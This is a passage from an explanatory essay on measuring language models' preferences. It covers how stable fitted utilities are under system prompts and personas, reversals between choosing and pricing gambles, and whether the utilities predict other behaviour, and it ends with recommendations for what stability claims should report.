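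However, the correlation depends heavily on which tasks a researcher includes. Suppose a prompt raises the utility of one task in eight by 3 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the default utilities have a standard deviation of 2, the old and new utilities will correlate at 0.90. If the tasks are more similar, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation will be only 0.45 (own calculation). The experiment used 48 tasks written specially for the eight topics, and these probably differ less in appeal than a set that ranges from competition mathematics to requests for help with crimes.

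A follow-up experiment fits this explanation. Its tasks combined a topic with a different type of work, such as a mathematics problem about cheese, and the prompt told Gemma that it hated cheese. The utilities under these prompts correlated fairly well with the default ones, apparently because Gemma still liked mathematics. A stated dislike of cheese therefore doesn't erase a model's other preferences, and a low correlation among a few dozen hobby tasks doesn't show that it does.

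### Is it unstable, or a different character?

A language model that follows its system prompt is doing what its developers trained it to do, so it may seem unfair to count the result as instability. For example, the low correlation between the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump doesn't show that the language model playing them has unstable preferences, because a good imitation has to give the two characters different preferences.

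*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* takes this possibility seriously. On one theory, a language model learns during its initial training to simulate many personas, and the prompt affects which of them answers. If so, the persona, not the network, would be the candidate for having preferences. Asking for the network's own preferences would make no more sense than asking for an actor's preferences while she is playing Lady Macbeth. A stable preference would be one that the same persona keeps.

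Gemma's activations partly support a different view, that several characters share some machinery for valuing things. The researcher trained a linear probe to predict task utilities from activations recorded under the default prompt. Under the system prompts about cheese and other topics, the new utilities correlated at 0.11 with the default utilities, but at 0.63 with the probe's predictions from activations recorded under the new prompts. The direction in the network that encoded the ranking had largely stayed the same even though the ranking had changed.

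The same probe worked fairly well for two invented personas, a practical Midwesterner (0.74) and an aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive (0.73). It did worse for a villain (0.38) and failed for a sadist (−0.16), whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. But a probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's utilities fairly well (0.68). The shared mechanism may not extend to every persona, or the default persona may be too narrow a sample to find it. Training on several personas helped even when the number of training tasks stayed the same.

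If every change of ranking counts as a change of character, no experiment could show that a model's preferences are unstable. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which preferences each prompt should change. A prompt that says "You hate cheese" should lower the ranking of cheese tasks and leave the order of the others unchanged. Typing errors should not affect the ranking at all. If the cheese prompt also reversed the model's preference between two gardening tasks, it would be hard to attribute the reversal to the character, because hating cheese is no reason to rank gardening tasks differently.

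The new preferences should also pass the same tests as the old ones. If a second run under the villain prompt reproduces the villain's scale with a small sigma, the prompt has produced a definite character to measure. If the scale fails to replicate even with many answers, the prompt has disrupted the model's choices without giving it different preferences.

Some differences between models persist across contexts. *GYROval* describes work by Trhlik and colleagues (2026), who scored nine models on emotions and personality traits in five deployment contexts. They used Kendall's W to measure how consistently the models kept the same rank order. W is 1 for identical orders and averages 0.2 by chance with five contexts. It averaged 0.66 in their results, ranging from 0.36 for the least stable trait to 0.90 for the most stable. These correspond to rank correlations between two contexts of about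 0.58, 0.20 and 0.88, respectively (own calculations). The results are exploratory and concern traits rather than values, but they suggest that stability across contexts should be established separately for each trait.

The philosophical question may not need an answer in practice. A company that deploys Gemma with its own system prompt will get the preferences that go with that prompt, whoever they belong to. Even with a small sigma, utilities measured under the default prompt could be a very poor guide to those preferences.

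### Choosing and pricing

A model may also express different preferences when it is asked to price options instead of choosing between them. An experiment posted online in 2026 tested this on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer bet that had a good chance of a modest prize and a riskier bet that had a smaller chance of a larger one. The experimenter asked each model which bet it preferred and what selling price it would put on each bet, with a separate conversation for each of these three questions. The experimenter asked each question ten times in every condition.

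Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and v the probability that the model prices the safer bet higher. If we draw a choice and a pair of prices independently, they disagree with probability

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If a model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, its choices and prices disagree 59% of the time. Some of this is random variation, since a model that was indifferent in both tasks would disagree with itself half the time. The experimenter therefore also calculated the difference between the two rates, |c − v|, which is the smallest disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce. Here it is 45%.

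| Reasoning setting | Disagreement | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| Highest | 30.7% | 27.1% |

When the models' choices and prices disagreed, the models had usually chosen the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher. People show the same pattern. One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the probability of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. The models rarely contradicted themselves on eight further pairs in which one bet was plainly better, so they could both choose and price sensibly in easy cases.

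The lower bound doesn't rule out a single preference behind the answers. O'Donoghue and colleagues show that a stable preference with symmetric noise requires only that c and v fall on the same side of one half. The earlier example of 60% for choices and 90% for valuations meets this condition, yet its lower bound is 30%. If the noise can be asymmetric, a stable preference can produce any combination of c and v.

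Small samples also inflate the lower bound. If a model is indifferent and has no real gap between choosing and pricing, ten answers to each question would still typically give a lower bound of about 16% (own calculation).

We can rewrite the disagreement as ½ − 2(c − ½)(v − ½). A stable preference with symmetric noise puts c and v on the same side of one half, so the product can't be negative and disagreement can't exceed 50% in any pair. At the lowest reasoning setting the average was 48.4%, just under this limit. For every pair to reflect one stable preference, either the choices or the prices would have to be close to 50/50 in nearly all of them, while the other was lopsided. That seems unlikely for models that handled the obvious pairs well, so some of the reversals are probably real.

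The results at the highest setting are weaker evidence, because a model with a single preference could easily produce averages very close to those reported. For example, a model that chose the safer bet 98% of the time and priced it higher 70% of the time would have a disagreement of 31% and a lower bound of 28% (own calculations). Counting the pairs in which c and v fall clearly on opposite sides of one half would give a much better answer than either average.

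A sigma fitted to the choices can't show whether a model would rank the bets the same way when pricing them. A model could choose the safer bet every time, which would give a tiny sigma, and still put a higher price on the riskier bet every time.

### From choices to other behaviour

Some evidence suggests that fitted utilities predict what language models say when they are not given two labelled options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a museum in Boston, and compared the answer with the utilities of all the possible answers. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. With ten paintings to choose from, random answers would do so 10% of the time. This does test whether the utilities still predict answers when the question format changes, but the model is still answering a question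 about what it would prefer.

Predictions become less reliable as the new task differs more from the original one. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* ranked the values that models express when answering 43,960 chat questions, each of which puts two values in competition. The rankings sometimes predicted how the models behaved on other questions, but not consistently.

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of evidence about values in 35 model configurations, using 5,144 situations from four collections. The models rated responses one at a time, chose between responses that put values in conflict, and answered freely. Their value profiles carried over best from ratings to choices and less well to free answers. Only 10 of the 17 configurations with usable behavioural data kept the same relation between their ratings and their choices across all four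 collections.

All 17 models tended to prefer their own earlier answers to alternatives that others had written. Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that models show reproducible continuity in their behaviour, but that the evidence doesn't support a single set of values behind all of it. For example, a model's preference for its own answers is highly repeatable, but it might reflect a familiar style as easily as a value.

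*GYROval* cites an even weaker link, a median rank correlation of 0.04 between models' answers to a standard values questionnaire and their free-text completions. Before concluding that the two have nothing in common, we'd need to know how consistent each measure is when repeated. If the questionnaire replicated at 0.9 and the free-text scores at 0.3, then even if both measured exactly the same values, we could expect a correlation of at most about 0.52 (own calculation), which is still far above 0.04.

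The hardest test is whether a model will work for what it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* applied this test to utilities that had passed all the usual checks. They predicted held-out choices with 94% average accuracy, and saving more members of a group almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer. The researchers asked seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition in which a winning entry would bring about a given outcome. In each pair of texts, one was written for an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models, which were not shown the outcomes, judged the texts.

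| What the prompt changed | Which side should win | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| The prize had high or low utility | High utility | 51.2% |
| The prompt did or didn't urge great effort | Urged | 76.8% |
| The prompt called the model "world-class" or "skilled" | World-class | 61.2% |
| The prize was harmful or there was no prize | No prize | 59.5% |

The 95% interval for the prize with high utility runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a large effect is very unlikely. Larger utility gaps didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The other rows show that the models could write better when urged to and that the judges could tell, which rules out the simplest explanations for the lack of a large effect.

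Another possible explanation is that the models ignored the prize because the prompts told them to focus only on the topic and never to mention the competition. Harmful prizes did make the writing worse in the same kind of competition, which is evidence against this explanation. But models are specifically trained not to assist with harm, so the worse writing may show only that they recognise a harmful request, not that they respond to prizes in general.

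The researchers infer that apparently misaligned preferences of this kind aren't necessarily a safety concern. That inference goes too far if the model's job is to make choices. A model that ranks patients or recommends where a charity should send money can act on a preference without trying any harder. The paper cites Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but that the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The fitted utilities may therefore predict a model's recommendations fairly well but its effort poorly.

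### What a claim of stability should report

Each kind of stability needs its own evidence, so a paper that calls a preference stable should say which kind it tested and give enough detail for readers to judge the number it reports.

| Kind of stability | What to report | What readers need to interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| On repetition | Sigma, or decisiveness | The anchor, the temperature and the range of options |
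| On remeasurement | The correlation between independent runs | The number of comparisons per option |
| Across settings | The correlation corrected for estimation error, the ratio of the utility spreads, and the share of pairs that clearly reversed | The full prompts, and which changes the researchers expected to matter |
| In other behaviour | The size of the effect, with its interval | A control showing that the behaviour can change at all |

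The ratio of the utility spreads would show a change of scale, which a correlation can't, but researchers would need an anchor to attribute that change to sigma. They should count a pair as reversed only if its choice proportions lie on opposite sides of 50% by more than sampling error would explain, because closely matched options will often swap places by chance.
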